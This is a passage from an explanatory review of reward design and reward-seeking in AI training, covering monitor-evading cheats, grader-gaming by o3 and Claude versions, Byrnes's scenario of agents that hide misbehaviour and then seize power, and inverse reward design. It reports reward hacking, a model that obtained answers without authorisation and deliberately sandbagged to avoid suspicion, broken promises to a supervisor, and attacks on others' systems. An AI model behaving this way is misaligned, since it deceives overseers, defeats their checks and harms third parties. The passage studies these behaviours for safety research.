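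Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gains 1 point for each lie, perhaps because the lie pleases the user. A checker can recognise lies on only 80 of the questions, and each lie it catches carries a 5-point penalty.

| Policy | If every lie cost 5 | If only detected lies cost 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never lie | 0 | 0 |
| Always lie | −400 | −300 |
| Lie only where the checker can't tell | −80 | 20 |

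The designer has the middle column in mind, but training uses the last one. A larger penalty doesn't help, because the best policy never incurs it. If lies gained nothing, the first and third policies would both earn 0, and two goals would fit the reward equally well, as with the CoinRun agent. If an undetected lie gains anything, the wrong goal earns more reward than the intended one.

In Ward and colleagues' arithmetic game, the monitor recognised every case in which the model replaced the test, but no other kind of cheating. When the researchers penalised the attempts it flagged, the model stopped replacing the test and learned to delete the check on repeated numbers instead, which it did in about 26% of attempts. The size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who relied on the monitor would have detected no cheating and might have concluded that the model was honest.

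In a smaller experiment, a very small model answers questions such as "What color is a banana?" and earns 1 point for the right answer. The reward function also adds 0.1 for certain filler words, which is a deliberate flaw. The monitor flags "actually", "exactly" and "quite" but misses "indeed". With an illustrative penalty of 0.5, the rewards would be as follows.

| Answer | Reward without a penalty | Reward with a penalty |
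|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Without a penalty, the model often used both "indeed" and "actually". With one, it said "indeed" every time.

Byrnes expects much worse than this from more capable agents. *Reward Function Design* describes an agent that, during training, first breaks rules in small, deniable ways and gets away with it. Because this keeps leading to reward, the agent learns that breaking rules without getting caught is good in general. Eventually it behaves well only while it waits for a chance to do something drastic, such as copying itself onto the internet and gathering money and power. Byrnes thinks nearly every reward function in the research literature eventually leads to this behavior, because nearly all of them depend only on the agent's visible actions and their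 effects on the world.

The experiments support the first step of this argument better than the last. Penalties taught models to cheat where the monitor couldn't detect it, but the monitors had deliberate blind spots, and the models learned a particular trick rather than a general tendency to break rules. Hacker-Opus is closer to what Byrnes fears, since its cheating spread from training tasks to attacks on other people's systems. But those attacks were means of completing its current task, and Qi and colleagues found no sign that it sought reward beyond the current episode.

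The argument is also mainly about a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet and would learn roughly as Byrnes thinks human brains do. Byrnes extends it to language models only if their competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning. One reader of the first post replied that a language model acquires its range of possible behaviour in pre-training and that reinforcement learning selects from this range, so any goals are only weakly implicit in the selected behaviour. Byrnes's condition is more plausible than it was in 2024 because a growing share of computing goes to post-training, but that doesn't mean an equal share of a model's competence comes from it.

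### Keeping the monitor out of the reward

Ward and colleagues' own method, GRAFT, uses the same imperfect monitor without letting it change the reward. They add two sets of new neurons to the model, one to keep and one to discard. Training updates both sets unless the monitor flags an attempt, in which case training updates only the discardable set. At the end, the researchers delete the discardable set, which ideally removes the tendency to cheat. They also train the model on separate programming problems that offer no way to cheat, with the discardable set switched off, so that the model learns to work without it.

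Under this method, a cheat that the monitor recognises gets the same reward as one that it misses, so training does not favour hidden cheats. In the arithmetic game, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts when it had both sets of neurons. After the deletion, it almost never cheated in any way, and in a version of the game that allowed no cheating, it solved about 16 percentage points more of the problems than before training. The monitor contributed to the drop in cheating. When the researchers ignored it and updated both sets of neurons on every attempt, the model still cheated about 22% of the time after the deletion.

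The problem is harder when the model learns hidden cheats alongside detectable ones, as it did in the small banana-type experiments. GRAFT also reduced the cheats that the monitor missed in those experiments. To keep performance up, however, the researchers had to penalise flagged cheats while only the permanent neurons were active, so part of the reward depended on the monitor again.

In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note that they tested only small models and simple monitors. The largest model they trained by reinforcement learning has 8 billion parameters. A more capable model might store what it learns from cheats the monitor misses in the neurons that aren't removed, because training updates those neurons on every unflagged attempt.

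### Good behaviour that spreads

If cheating in training can spread to other tasks, good behaviour might spread too. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that it did when OpenAI researchers trained a model on realistic scenarios that called for beneficial traits.

These scenarios made up only 5% of the training data, and the rest was OpenAI's standard mixture for reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a second model from the same starting point, with the same amount of compute, on the standard mixture alone. The model trained with the scenarios did better on all seven beneficial traits held out of training as tests. It also did better on 44 of 53 other, independently developed evaluations, which covered subjects including deception, scheming, reward hacking, health and mental health.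 The average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points, and the improvement persisted under adversarial pressure.

The comparison is strong because both models received the same amount of training. It is evidence against the more pessimistic view that such rewards teach a model only to satisfy one particular grader. If the model had learned only to recognise the training scenarios and behave well in them, its scores on deception or reward hacking would probably not have risen.

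It doesn't refute Byrnes, though. The evaluations score what a model does, so a model that has become more honest can get the same result as one that has become more honest only where a lie might be discovered. Telling them apart would require tests in which the model has good reason to believe that nobody can detect a lie, although the researchers can. An average over many evaluations can also hide the few that matter. Hacker-Opus, for example, looked aligned on ordinary evaluations but failed those that offered a reward for misbehaving.

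The OpenAI result and Hacker-Opus together suggest that the behavior that spreads to other tasks depends on what the reward reinforces. Both models went through large amounts of reinforcement learning, but Hacker-Opus became willing to attack strangers' computers for an answer key, while the OpenAI model became better behaved on most tests. A developer who removes loopholes from training environments and adds scenarios that reward honesty is therefore also changing how the model behaves on other tasks.

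### Rewards that read internal states

Byrnes wants reward functions that depend on what happens inside the agent as well as on what it does. A few already exist, such as rewards for curiosity, which depend on what is new to the agent rather than on what it achieves. But the main model for the proposal is human social life.

Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being offering a person a button that would destroy a planet of peaceful aliens and get the person's spouse a bubble tea. Nobody would ever find out. Most people would refuse however often they got the offer, whereas an agent with an ordinary reward function would learn that doing harm is rewarded when it has no consequences for the agent.

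According to Byrnes, the difference is that people receive rewards and penalties for their own thoughts, as with the fear of a spider they can't see. Making a friend proud feels good, but so does just imagining the friend finding out. Byrnes suspects that people do this thousands of times a day and that it explains much of what we call pride. A misdeed therefore carries a penalty even if nobody else learns of it, because the person who committed it knows.

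For an AI, the equivalent would be a reward function with access to the network's internal activity. If a detector could recognise when a model is about to output something it represents as false, the reward could penalise lying directly, including on the 20 questions the checker can't judge.

Such a detector is also a monitor, so training would reward the model for exploiting its errors in the same way. Suppose it recognises 90% of the lies that the checker misses. The average reward for one of these lies is then 1 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5, so the model does better by being honest. But if it finds a way of lying that the detector recognises less than 20% of the time, lying becomes the better strategy again. Ward and colleagues cite work in which models trained against a judge learned to cheat too subtly for the judge to notice, or tricked it by impersonating it. A model trained against a detector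 of internal activity might learn to represent its lies differently. That could be harder than finding a new trick with the tests, which would be an advantage, but the change could also make the detector useless for every other purpose.

Current detectors are too weak to rule this out. The probes that predicted from a model's neurons whether it would answer correctly were only modestly better than a guess based on the length of the question. A detector for honesty also needs examples of lies, and people can label only the lies they know about. It might therefore learn to recognise only the kind of lie that people catch, and so fail to separate lying from getting caught, just as the reward did.

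The evidence from people is uncertain too. Byrnes says the hypothesis about the brain needs much more experimental data. People with normal social instincts also deceive others and rationalise it. Byrnes presents the idea as a direction for research, admits to not having all the answers and accepts that there may be no suitable reward function.

Byrnes also considers limiting how much the reward keeps shaping an agent's goals. An agent that keeps learning from a flawed reward fits it more and more closely, including its errors. By blocking some updates to the agent, a developer can prevent it from learning that undetected misdeeds are rewarded. Byrnes thinks stopping all updates at a fixed time is too crude, so the developer would have to block only certain kinds of update in certain situations. The agent would also keep whatever goal it had learned by then. If the coin had been at the end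 of every level so far, that goal might be to go right.

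## Do trained agents come to pursue the reward itself?

The CoinRun agent's training was consistent with several goals, including "do whatever earns reward", which is consistent with any agent's training. An agent that pursued this goal well would have followed the coin wherever it was placed. It would also exploit every flaw it could find in its reward function, and its behaviour would be hard to predict once the rewards stopped. Many researchers expected very capable agents to pursue reward in this way, because textbooks describe reinforcement learning as maximising reward. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that such agents usually won't have reward as their goal.

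### What a reward does when it arrives

Turner starts with someone who goes out for pizza after work. On the way, they think that it will be fun to see their friends, that the shop is nearby and that it's time to take out their wallet. The first bite triggers a reward in the brain, and learning makes the thoughts that led to it more likely in similar situations. Learning strengthens a thought about reward only if the person was also thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be.

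Suppose a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever in the network recognises trash and moves the arm. Later the robot learns what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, the update would make it more likely to do so again, but nothing in its training has given it a reason to want that. A robot that cares about putting trash away has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would turn the robot into one that presses buttons and ignores trash. It might still want to control the button so that nobody else could change its aims. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner shaped the essay, classes this motive as power-seeking rather than reward-seeking.

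Textbook theorems seem to contradict this because they guarantee that certain algorithms find the policy with the highest return. Value iteration, for example, repeatedly passes the value of each state back to the states that lead to it. With a discount factor of 0.9, a drug that gives a reward of 1,000 on the 20th step is worth 135 at the start. An ordinary life that brings 10 at every step is worth 100, so the algorithm selects the path to the drug. Turner replies that the guarantee holds only if the algorithm evaluates every option, including drugs. A real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so useful agents won't explore that way.

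A second objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for reproductive fitness, but few people pursue fitness as a goal.

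That answer works when the different goals earn the same reward. But on coding tasks with faulty tests, a model that aims for a high score earns more than one that aims for a working program. Even on those tasks, a model that aims only to make the tests pass earns as much as one that aims for reward.

The essay argues from how updates work and reports no experiments. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting it to model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust the policy directly instead of using a model of the environment to plan. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that calculates the reward of each possible plan and picks the plan with the highest, would take control of its own reward, but doesn't think real training produces anything like it.

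Turner also corrected the original explanation of policy gradients, in which reward strengthened the computations that came before it. That isn't true in general, and in the current version Turner claims only that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. This premise is weaker because several different motives inside a network could produce the same action.

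### Models that already know about graders

The outcome in the pizza story depends largely on what the person was thinking beforehand. Someone who thinks "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" will have that thought more easily next time, and may gradually come to act for the sake of reward. Turner thinks this has happened to some people. In a footnote, Turner guesses that most people would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure, but doubts that pleasure is the same thing as the brain's reward signal.

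A robot that knows only about trash can't easily start to pursue reward itself, but a language model can, because it has read about reward models, test suites and benchmarks before reinforcement learning begins. Turner wrote in 2022 that starting from a pretrained language model changes the initial computations in a way the essay had not analysed. Turner also allowed that a broad curriculum might favour thoughts about reward, since mazes and sonnets would both strengthen them, while only mazes would strengthen a habit of solving mazes.

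Current models do think about how their work will be graded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from several developers. Early in training, versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adapted their answers to it. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then handed in a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's researchers found an internal representation of the grader. Steering the model away from this representation changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

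Turner's test is whether an agent would take reward without the task over the task without reward. One late version of OpenAI's o3 faced a similar choice when a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and returned 4. Højmark and colleagues chose this transcript because it was striking. Across their tests for reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so the models sometimes acted on the grader without writing about it.

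Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. This is a looser standard than Turner's. A model can meet it in coding tasks but not in conversation, and it may pursue the grader's approval for its own sake or only to avoid modification. Turner could therefore be right that reward rarely becomes an agent's main goal, even if reward-seeking is common.

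Reward-seeking also differs from reward hacking, which concerns what an agent does rather than why. Meinke (2026) uses four cases to distinguish the two in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*.

| Case | Reward hacking | Reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| A boat circles a lagoon for points | Yes | No |
| A model hard-codes answers because it expects a higher score | Yes | Yes |
| A model decides against hard-coding because a grader would probably notice | No | Yes |
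| A model solves the task without thinking about its score | No | No |

The last two look the same from outside. Falling rates of visible cheating therefore don't show that reward-seeking is falling.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

To tell such models apart, Højmark and colleagues change what a model believes about its grader and check whether its behaviour changes to match. Describing the grader's preferences in the prompt would be simplest, but models may disbelieve the description or recognise a test. One model chose the option that users preferred, reasoning that the graders would reward it.

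The researchers instead continue training the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, in which the belief is true. The documents describe only what the grader and other parties prefer. If they also showed AI models obeying the grader, the model might simply imitate that behavior.

A model's response to a single belief about its grader doesn't show whether it is trying to please the grader. Suppose a model learns that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, and starts using them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. This problem came up in preliminary experiments. A model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership read that European Union law required list comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law,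 and started using them.

Højmark and colleagues therefore train two copies. One learns that the grader prefers a feature f and that another party, such as users, prefers its opposite. The other copy learns the reverse. The grader gap is

R(grader wants f, users want the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, users want f)

where R is the share of answers that contain f. If the copies use comprehensions in 70% and 30% of their answers, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. If they use them in 45% and 55%, it is −10, so the model leans towards users. A model that ignores both parties scores about 0.

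Percentages are hard to compare near 0 and 100, where there is little room to move, so the study mostly reports the gap in log-odds, replacing each R with ln(R/(1 − R)). On this scale, a rise from 50% to 80% and a rise from 98% to 99.5% both count as about 1.4, because each multiplies the odds by about four.

The first experiments used three matters of coding style with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether a program should handle errors or stop when one occurs. They compared the preferences of the grader, the worldwide community of users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. The law served as a control because a coding model has little reason to follow it. The researchers generated about 4,600 documents for each party's preference.

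They applied the method to successive versions of o3 from a single capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap between the grader and each of the other parties tended to grow during training, while the gaps among the other parties stayed flat or changed comparatively little. This comparison is the most persuasive part of the result, because a model that had only become better at absorbing documents should have become more responsive to all the parties. The strength of the trend varied across the sets of tasks.

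### Keeping a promise to a supervisor

Quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested a choice between honesty and finishing the job. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, and then finds it can't complete the task without it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards completion by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise, and log-odds calculated from the rounded percentages.

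| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

Before reading any documents, the late version already broke its promise at about the 87% rate shown in the table. Reading that the grader rewards completion therefore had little effect on this rate, which changed a great deal when the documents said the grader rewards honesty. Perhaps the model was already treating completion as what the grader rewards.

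In the earlier version, both sets of documents pushed the rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that documents about honesty make models more honest whatever the grader is supposed to reward. That is a good reason to compare the two copies with each other rather than with the original model.

The 9% is only partly good news, because the documents in that copy described OpenAI's leadership as preferring completion, so the model kept its promises against the developer's apparent wishes. The same disposition led to honesty in one copy and broken promises in the other. In their summary of the study, Højmark and colleagues report a similar pattern in a second test, where the model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

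None of these versions is the o3 that OpenAI released, which also went through safety training. In the discussion under *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who examined o3's reasoning says the biggest question is how much of the tendency is undone and how much is only masked, and concludes that it is "definitely not completely undone". The same researcher recalls that people commonly reacted to the early findings by saying o3 was just seeking reward within the current episode and so was less of a concern.

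Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, disagrees with that reaction. A competent reward-seeker behaves well while it expects a capable grader to be watching, and badly once it predicts that the grader is absent or easy to fool. Meinke cites an incident in which models broke into Hugging Face. Training had surely never rewarded breaking into that site, so Meinke thinks the models worked out the attack from a general pursuit of high reward. But a model trying to finish its task by any means might have done the same without considering reward, so we can't tell from the incident alone which motive led to the attack.

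### Does the method measure the right thing?

Nobody knows what o3 aims at, so Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models whose aims they had set. They trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please the company's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, each version's gaps favoured the party it had learned to please, which showed that the method doesn't always point to the grader.

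Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat. The one based on gpt-oss-120b had an average grader gap for comprehensions of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, changed far less after similar training. This matched Redwood's own view of how deeply each model had internalised cheating. The models had learned to cheat on tests, which has nothing to do with comprehensions, so the larger gap suggests that learning to cheat made the gpt-oss model more responsive to graders in general.

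These models are extreme cases, and telling them apart is easier than measuring a mild tendency. The documents about the grader might also be slightly more persuasive than those about users, although the researchers tried to match their length, variety and tone. In some environments the models seldom recalled what the documents had taught them, so a small gap can mean either that a model doesn't care what the grader wants or that it never absorbed the belief.

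### The Olmo 3 result

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 but did not find the effect. The developers of this open model have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so anyone can compare the two. vigji did the work as a project for ARENA, an AI safety course, and has released the code, the documents and all the models' outputs.

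Differences in training could explain this. According to the release post *Olmo 3*, the standard versions learn first from the outputs of other leading models, then from preferences, and finally from checkable rewards. Imitation may already have set most of their habits, leaving reinforcement learning less to change. OpenAI's run was probably also much larger. If these differences are the cause, reward-seeking depends on how much reinforcement learning a model gets and what training comes before it, and checkable rewards don't always produce it.

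The model's knowledge could also affect the result, because the method works only if the grader in the documents corresponds to something the model already represents. Højmark and colleagues expect more capable models to represent more clearly who trains and scores them. Olmo 3 is comparatively small, so it might not connect a memo about graders with its own situation. It would then show no gap even if it had learned to chase high scores in other ways.

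Training a copy of Olmo 3 to please its grader and then measuring the copy's gap would help separate these explanations. A large gap would mean that the method works on Olmo 3 and that the model's ordinary training didn't produce reward-seeking. The developers have also released "RL Zero" versions, which go straight from pre-training to large-scale reinforcement learning. Comparing them with the ordinary model would show whether the imitation training they skip matters.

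So far, one training run has shown the effect and one has not. Meinke's statement that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking is based on broader evidence, including what models write in their reasoning. But the Olmo result is evidence against applying that statement to every model trained on checkable answers.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Designers usually respond to a wrongly learned goal by making training more varied, as when Langosco and colleagues moved some of the coins. But *Physics of RL*, which sets out a toy model of how motives compete during training, hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

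Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, summarises the model in words. For each kind of task, a language model has several motives it might act on, and each leads to behaviour that earns a certain average reward. When a behaviour earns a high reward, the language model gets better at it, and the motive behind it grows stronger while the others weaken. Both carry over to other tasks to the extent that those tasks are similar.

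A calculation shows why variety matters. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts, thinking about the grader in 1% of them and otherwise relying on a habit specific to the kind of task it is doing.

| Kinds of task | Practice for each habit | Practice at reasoning about graders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,900 | 100 |
| 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 100 |

The model practises each habit on only one kind of task, while everything it learns about graders is useful on all of them. Suppose the behaviour with more practice earns more reward, and the model initially reasons about graders in 1% of attempts. Reasoning about graders then wins out once there are more than 99 kinds of task. If the initial rate is 0.1%, the threshold is 999. A tenfold drop in the initial rate needs about ten times as many kinds of task to offset it, which gives a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. *Physics of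 RL* also finds a roughly straight boundary on such a plot.

The calculation assumes that skill at reasoning about graders carries over completely between kinds of task, but practice at guessing what a unit test checks may not help much with guessing what a poetry judge likes. If only a tenth of the skill carried over, training on 1,000 kinds of task would give the model the equivalent of about 10 attempts' practice on each, roughly as much as the habits get.

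Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) aims to replace qualitative arguments of this kind with measurements. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They report verifying it on different training pipelines and models.

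In the simplest case, with one kind of task and small updates that favour responses in proportion to their reward, a formula familiar from evolutionary biology gives the pressure on a trait:

change in p ≈ η × p(1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

Here p is the share of responses that show the trait and η is the size of the update. Suppose reasoning about the grader raises the average reward from 0.6 to 0.9. When p is 1%, the change is about 0.003η, and when p is 50%, it is 0.075η, or about 25 times as much. A rare trait can therefore spread slowly for a long time and then quickly, even if the rewards stay the same.

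The formula also expresses Turner's reply about selection. If aiming at reward and aiming at the task lead to the same reward, the difference in brackets is zero and training favours neither. But for the same reason, training can't remove existing reward-seeking from a model that correctly guesses what its grader wants.

When an agent trains on several kinds of task, an update on one also shifts the trait on the others. Every task therefore reinforces a trait that helps on all of them, while a specialised habit is reinforced only by its own task. This is another argument for the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely.

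The growing grader gap in o3 fits this hypothesis but doesn't test it, because the versions differed in training time, not task variety. A direct test would be to train several copies for the same time on different numbers of task types and compare their gaps.

### Too many updates or too few

Stopping the updates sooner would keep an agent from learning its reward's errors. But Byrnes points out that the agent's motives would then be only loosely tied to the reward, and so may have little to do with what the designer wanted.

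Suppose a coding model can act on three motives. Aiming to write code that merely looks right earns an average reward of 0.60, aiming to solve the problem earns 0.90, and aiming to pass the tests by any means earns 0.92, because 2% of the tasks have tests that only a trick will pass. Each round of training multiplies each motive's share by e to the power of its average reward, then rescales the three shares to add up to 100%.

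| Rounds | Look right | Solve the problem | Pass the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 10 | 31% | 61% | 8% |
| 20 | 2% | 84% | 14% |
| 100 | 0% | 55% | 45% |
| 200 | 0% | 14% | 86% |

The best time to stop training is after about 22 rounds, but the developer cannot easily recognise that point because solving the problem and passing the tests lead to the same result on 98% of the tasks, and the average reward never stops rising. Passing the tests overtakes solving the problem after about 110 rounds. Repairing nine-tenths of the faulty tasks would delay this to about 1,100 rounds, but a long enough training run would still reach that point.

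Turner is more hopeful about letting motives form first and relying on the agent to protect them. Turner advises keeping the reward button away from an AI until it can predict what pressing it would do, as parents would keep cocaine away from a baby. An agent that already cares about putting trash away would then decline to press the button. This depends on the agent having the right motives by that point, because it would have the same reason to protect the wrong ones. After ten rounds, the coding model still falls back on its old habit in almost a third of cases, writing code that only looks right, and a model that resisted further updates would keep that habit.

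## Can an agent treat its reward as evidence about the objective?

An agent that maximises its reward treats the reward function as correct even in situations the designer never considered. It could instead treat the function as evidence, infer what the designer probably wanted, and act on that.

### The designer who forgot about lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to drive to a target. She expects dirt paths and grass, so her reward function favours getting there quickly and staying off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, so the function gives it an arbitrary value, and a robot that optimises the function as written may drive into the lava.

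Their method assumes that designers tend to choose reward functions that work well in the environment they have in mind:

P(R-hat | R) ∝ exp(β × V(R, R-hat))

Here V(R, R-hat) is the value, judged by the true objective R, of the behaviour that R-hat produces in the training environment. The constant β measures the designer's skill. At 0 all reward functions are equally likely, and at high values the designer nearly always picks the best one. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each objective once the robot has seen the reward function:

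P(R | R-hat) ∝ P(R) × exp(β × V(R, R-hat)) / Z(R)

P(R) is the probability of R before seeing the designer's reward function, and Z(R) sums exp(β × V) over all the reward functions the designer could have written. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the robot must therefore know which options the designer had and how an agent would behave under the one she chose.

Suppose Alice's map has a short route over grass and a longer one over dirt. If she cares about the grass, the dirt route is worth 3 to her and the grass route 1. If she cares only about speed, the dirt route is worth 1 and the grass route 2. She could write a reward function for either route, and she writes the one that sends the robot over dirt. The robot starts with no idea whether lava is very good or very bad. With β at 1, its beliefs change as follows.

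| Possible objective | Before | Chance that Alice writes this reward | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect grass, lava is bad | 25% | 88% | 38% |
| Protect grass, lava is good | 25% | 88% | 38% |
| Hurry, lava is bad | 25% | 27% | 12% |
| Hurry, lava is good | 25% | 27% | 12% |

The robot is now fairly sure that Alice cares about grass. It has learned nothing about lava, because neither route on her map crosses any.

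This uncertainty doesn't protect the robot if it maximises the average over the possible objectives. The objectives that make lava good cancel out those that make it bad, so the robot treats lava as neutral ground and takes any shortcut through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route that does best under the least favourable objective in a sample. The robot then drives round the lava, but it would also drive round a pot of gold that Alice had forgotten to mention, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Liu and colleagues later similarly trained agents for the worst objective that fits a known correlation.

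Planning for the worst case also needs a point of comparison, as the one-tile vacuum cleaner shows. Suppose its designer gave it +1 each time it sucked up dirt, assuming it couldn't dump the dirt again. She might have wanted it to suck up dirt or to keep the tile clean, since both objectives lead to the same behaviour if it can't dump dirt. A new model that can dump dirt plans over ten steps, treating both objectives as possible.

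| Plan | Times dirt is sucked up | Steps with a clean tile | Worse of the two | Worse of the two, compared with behaviour in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and wait | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Suck and dump in turn | 5 | 5 | 5 | −5 |

The cautious machine dumps dirt if it compares plans by their raw reward totals. When it instead measures each plan against what it did in training, it cleans the tile and waits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points for their robot, and its average experience in training worked best.

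One test used maps of 70% dirt and 30% grass, with lava then added to 5% of the squares, and counted the runs in which the robot touched lava. The robot that inferred the objective touched lava in far fewer runs than one that took the reward literally. In another test, two sensors had always given matching readings during training, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The literal robot relied on whichever sensor its reward used, while the other robot went to a target that both sensors identified.

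A more realistic version had no lava detector. The robot saw only 50 numbers for each square, and the researchers fitted its reward to 1,000 examples of known terrain. The method worked about as well as before. Both robots did much worse when the reward relied on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The robot that took its reward literally did worse because the classifier was quite likely to mistake at least one lava square for the target. The other robot had a harder inference to make, because it had to use the raw numbers to explain behaviour planned with the classifier's labels.

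The researchers picked the reward functions themselves instead of having human designers write them, so the results show what a robot can infer if its assumption about designers is right, but not whether that assumption holds for real designers.

### Two staples or one of each

A reward function is only one kind of evidence about what a person wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a more general model, a two-player game in which only the human knows the objective but both players are scored on it. The robot therefore does better by finding out what the human wants. For example, if it sees someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to make coffee for them rather than adopt their desire for coffee as its own.

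The human gains by teaching the robot, which can mean doing the task less well. In one example, a person makes two office supplies, then a robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. The person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51.

| The person makes | Value of the person's items | The robot then makes | Value of the robot's items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 |
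| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 |

Someone working alone would do better to choose two staples, but that choice suggests a strong preference for staples. The person gives up 0.02 to show that the two items are worth about the same, and gains 4.1 in return. In simulations with 500 random objectives on a grid, robots also did better after watching demonstrations designed to teach than after watching ones designed to score well.

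The result depends on how competent the robot expects the person to be. If it expects random behaviour, it learns nothing from watching. If it expects perfection, many objectives predict the same demonstration, and the person has no way to tell the robot which one is right. Regret was lowest when the robot expected the person to choose well usually but not always.

### When the reward reading is false

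In both of these models, the robot receives accurate evidence. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose reward readings may be wrong. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The paper's model has a true reward for each state and a corruption function that turns it into the reward the agent observes.

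If the corruption can take any form, the agent can't learn the true reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Every possible world then has a counterpart in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r but the observed rewards stay the same. In the shower example, a high reading may mean that showering is good, or that showering is bad and the robot should be baking cakes. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both, and its true rewards over t steps in the two worlds add up to t. Everitt and colleagues prove that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

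A more surprising theorem shows that an agent can do as badly as one that simply maximises its reward readings, even if it knows that only a few states are corrupt, can move freely, and uses the readings purely as evidence about the true reward. Suppose the agent visits all 100 states and settles on the one that seems best. The same readings could come from a world with just two corrupt states, where the chosen state has the lowest true reward and the state that looked worst has the highest. In that world, both agents lose 0.99 at every step.

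This is a worst case, and an agent that rightly considers such worlds unlikely can still do well on average. But the theorem shows that regarding reward as evidence isn't enough to make an agent safe. Everitt and colleagues write that doing so is "no magic bullet". *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* similarly concludes that agents in general can't learn to maximise rewards that depend on a hidden state, even when every mistake is reversible.

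The agent learns about the shower only while standing in it, so it needs evidence from elsewhere. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn a state's true reward if it gets information about that state from a place known to be free of corruption, or from more than 2q places when at most q are corrupt. If at most one place is corrupt, three are enough because at least two give the correct answer.

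Some sources of information fit these conditions better than others. A person can carefully evaluate the robot's behaviour back in the laboratory, where its sensors are known to work. Stories can describe almost any situation from almost anywhere. Watching people act is a borderline case, because an action mostly gives information about nearby places. Suppose a robot always sees a person choose to stay in one room. The person may like the room, or the robot's camera may misread their movements there. If the robot thinks a faulty camera is less likely, and no information from elsewhere settles the question, it will stay in that room permanently.

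The conditions suit faulty sensors, because a sensor that fails in the shower can work in the kitchen. They don't suit mistaken judges, because a person who wrongly approves of a piece of code will approve of it wherever they are, and so will others with the same misconception. Everitt and colleagues accept that such errors probably need different assumptions.

An agent that can't cross-check its reward readings can still limit how hard it optimises, as penalties on changing a policy do. Everitt and colleagues studied quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random among states whose reward reading exceeds a threshold. They tested it with a threshold of 0.2 on a grid with one corrupt square, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and one, two or four good squares worth 0.9 each.

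| Good squares | Q-learning, observed reward | Q-learning, true reward | Quantilising, observed reward | Quantilising, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
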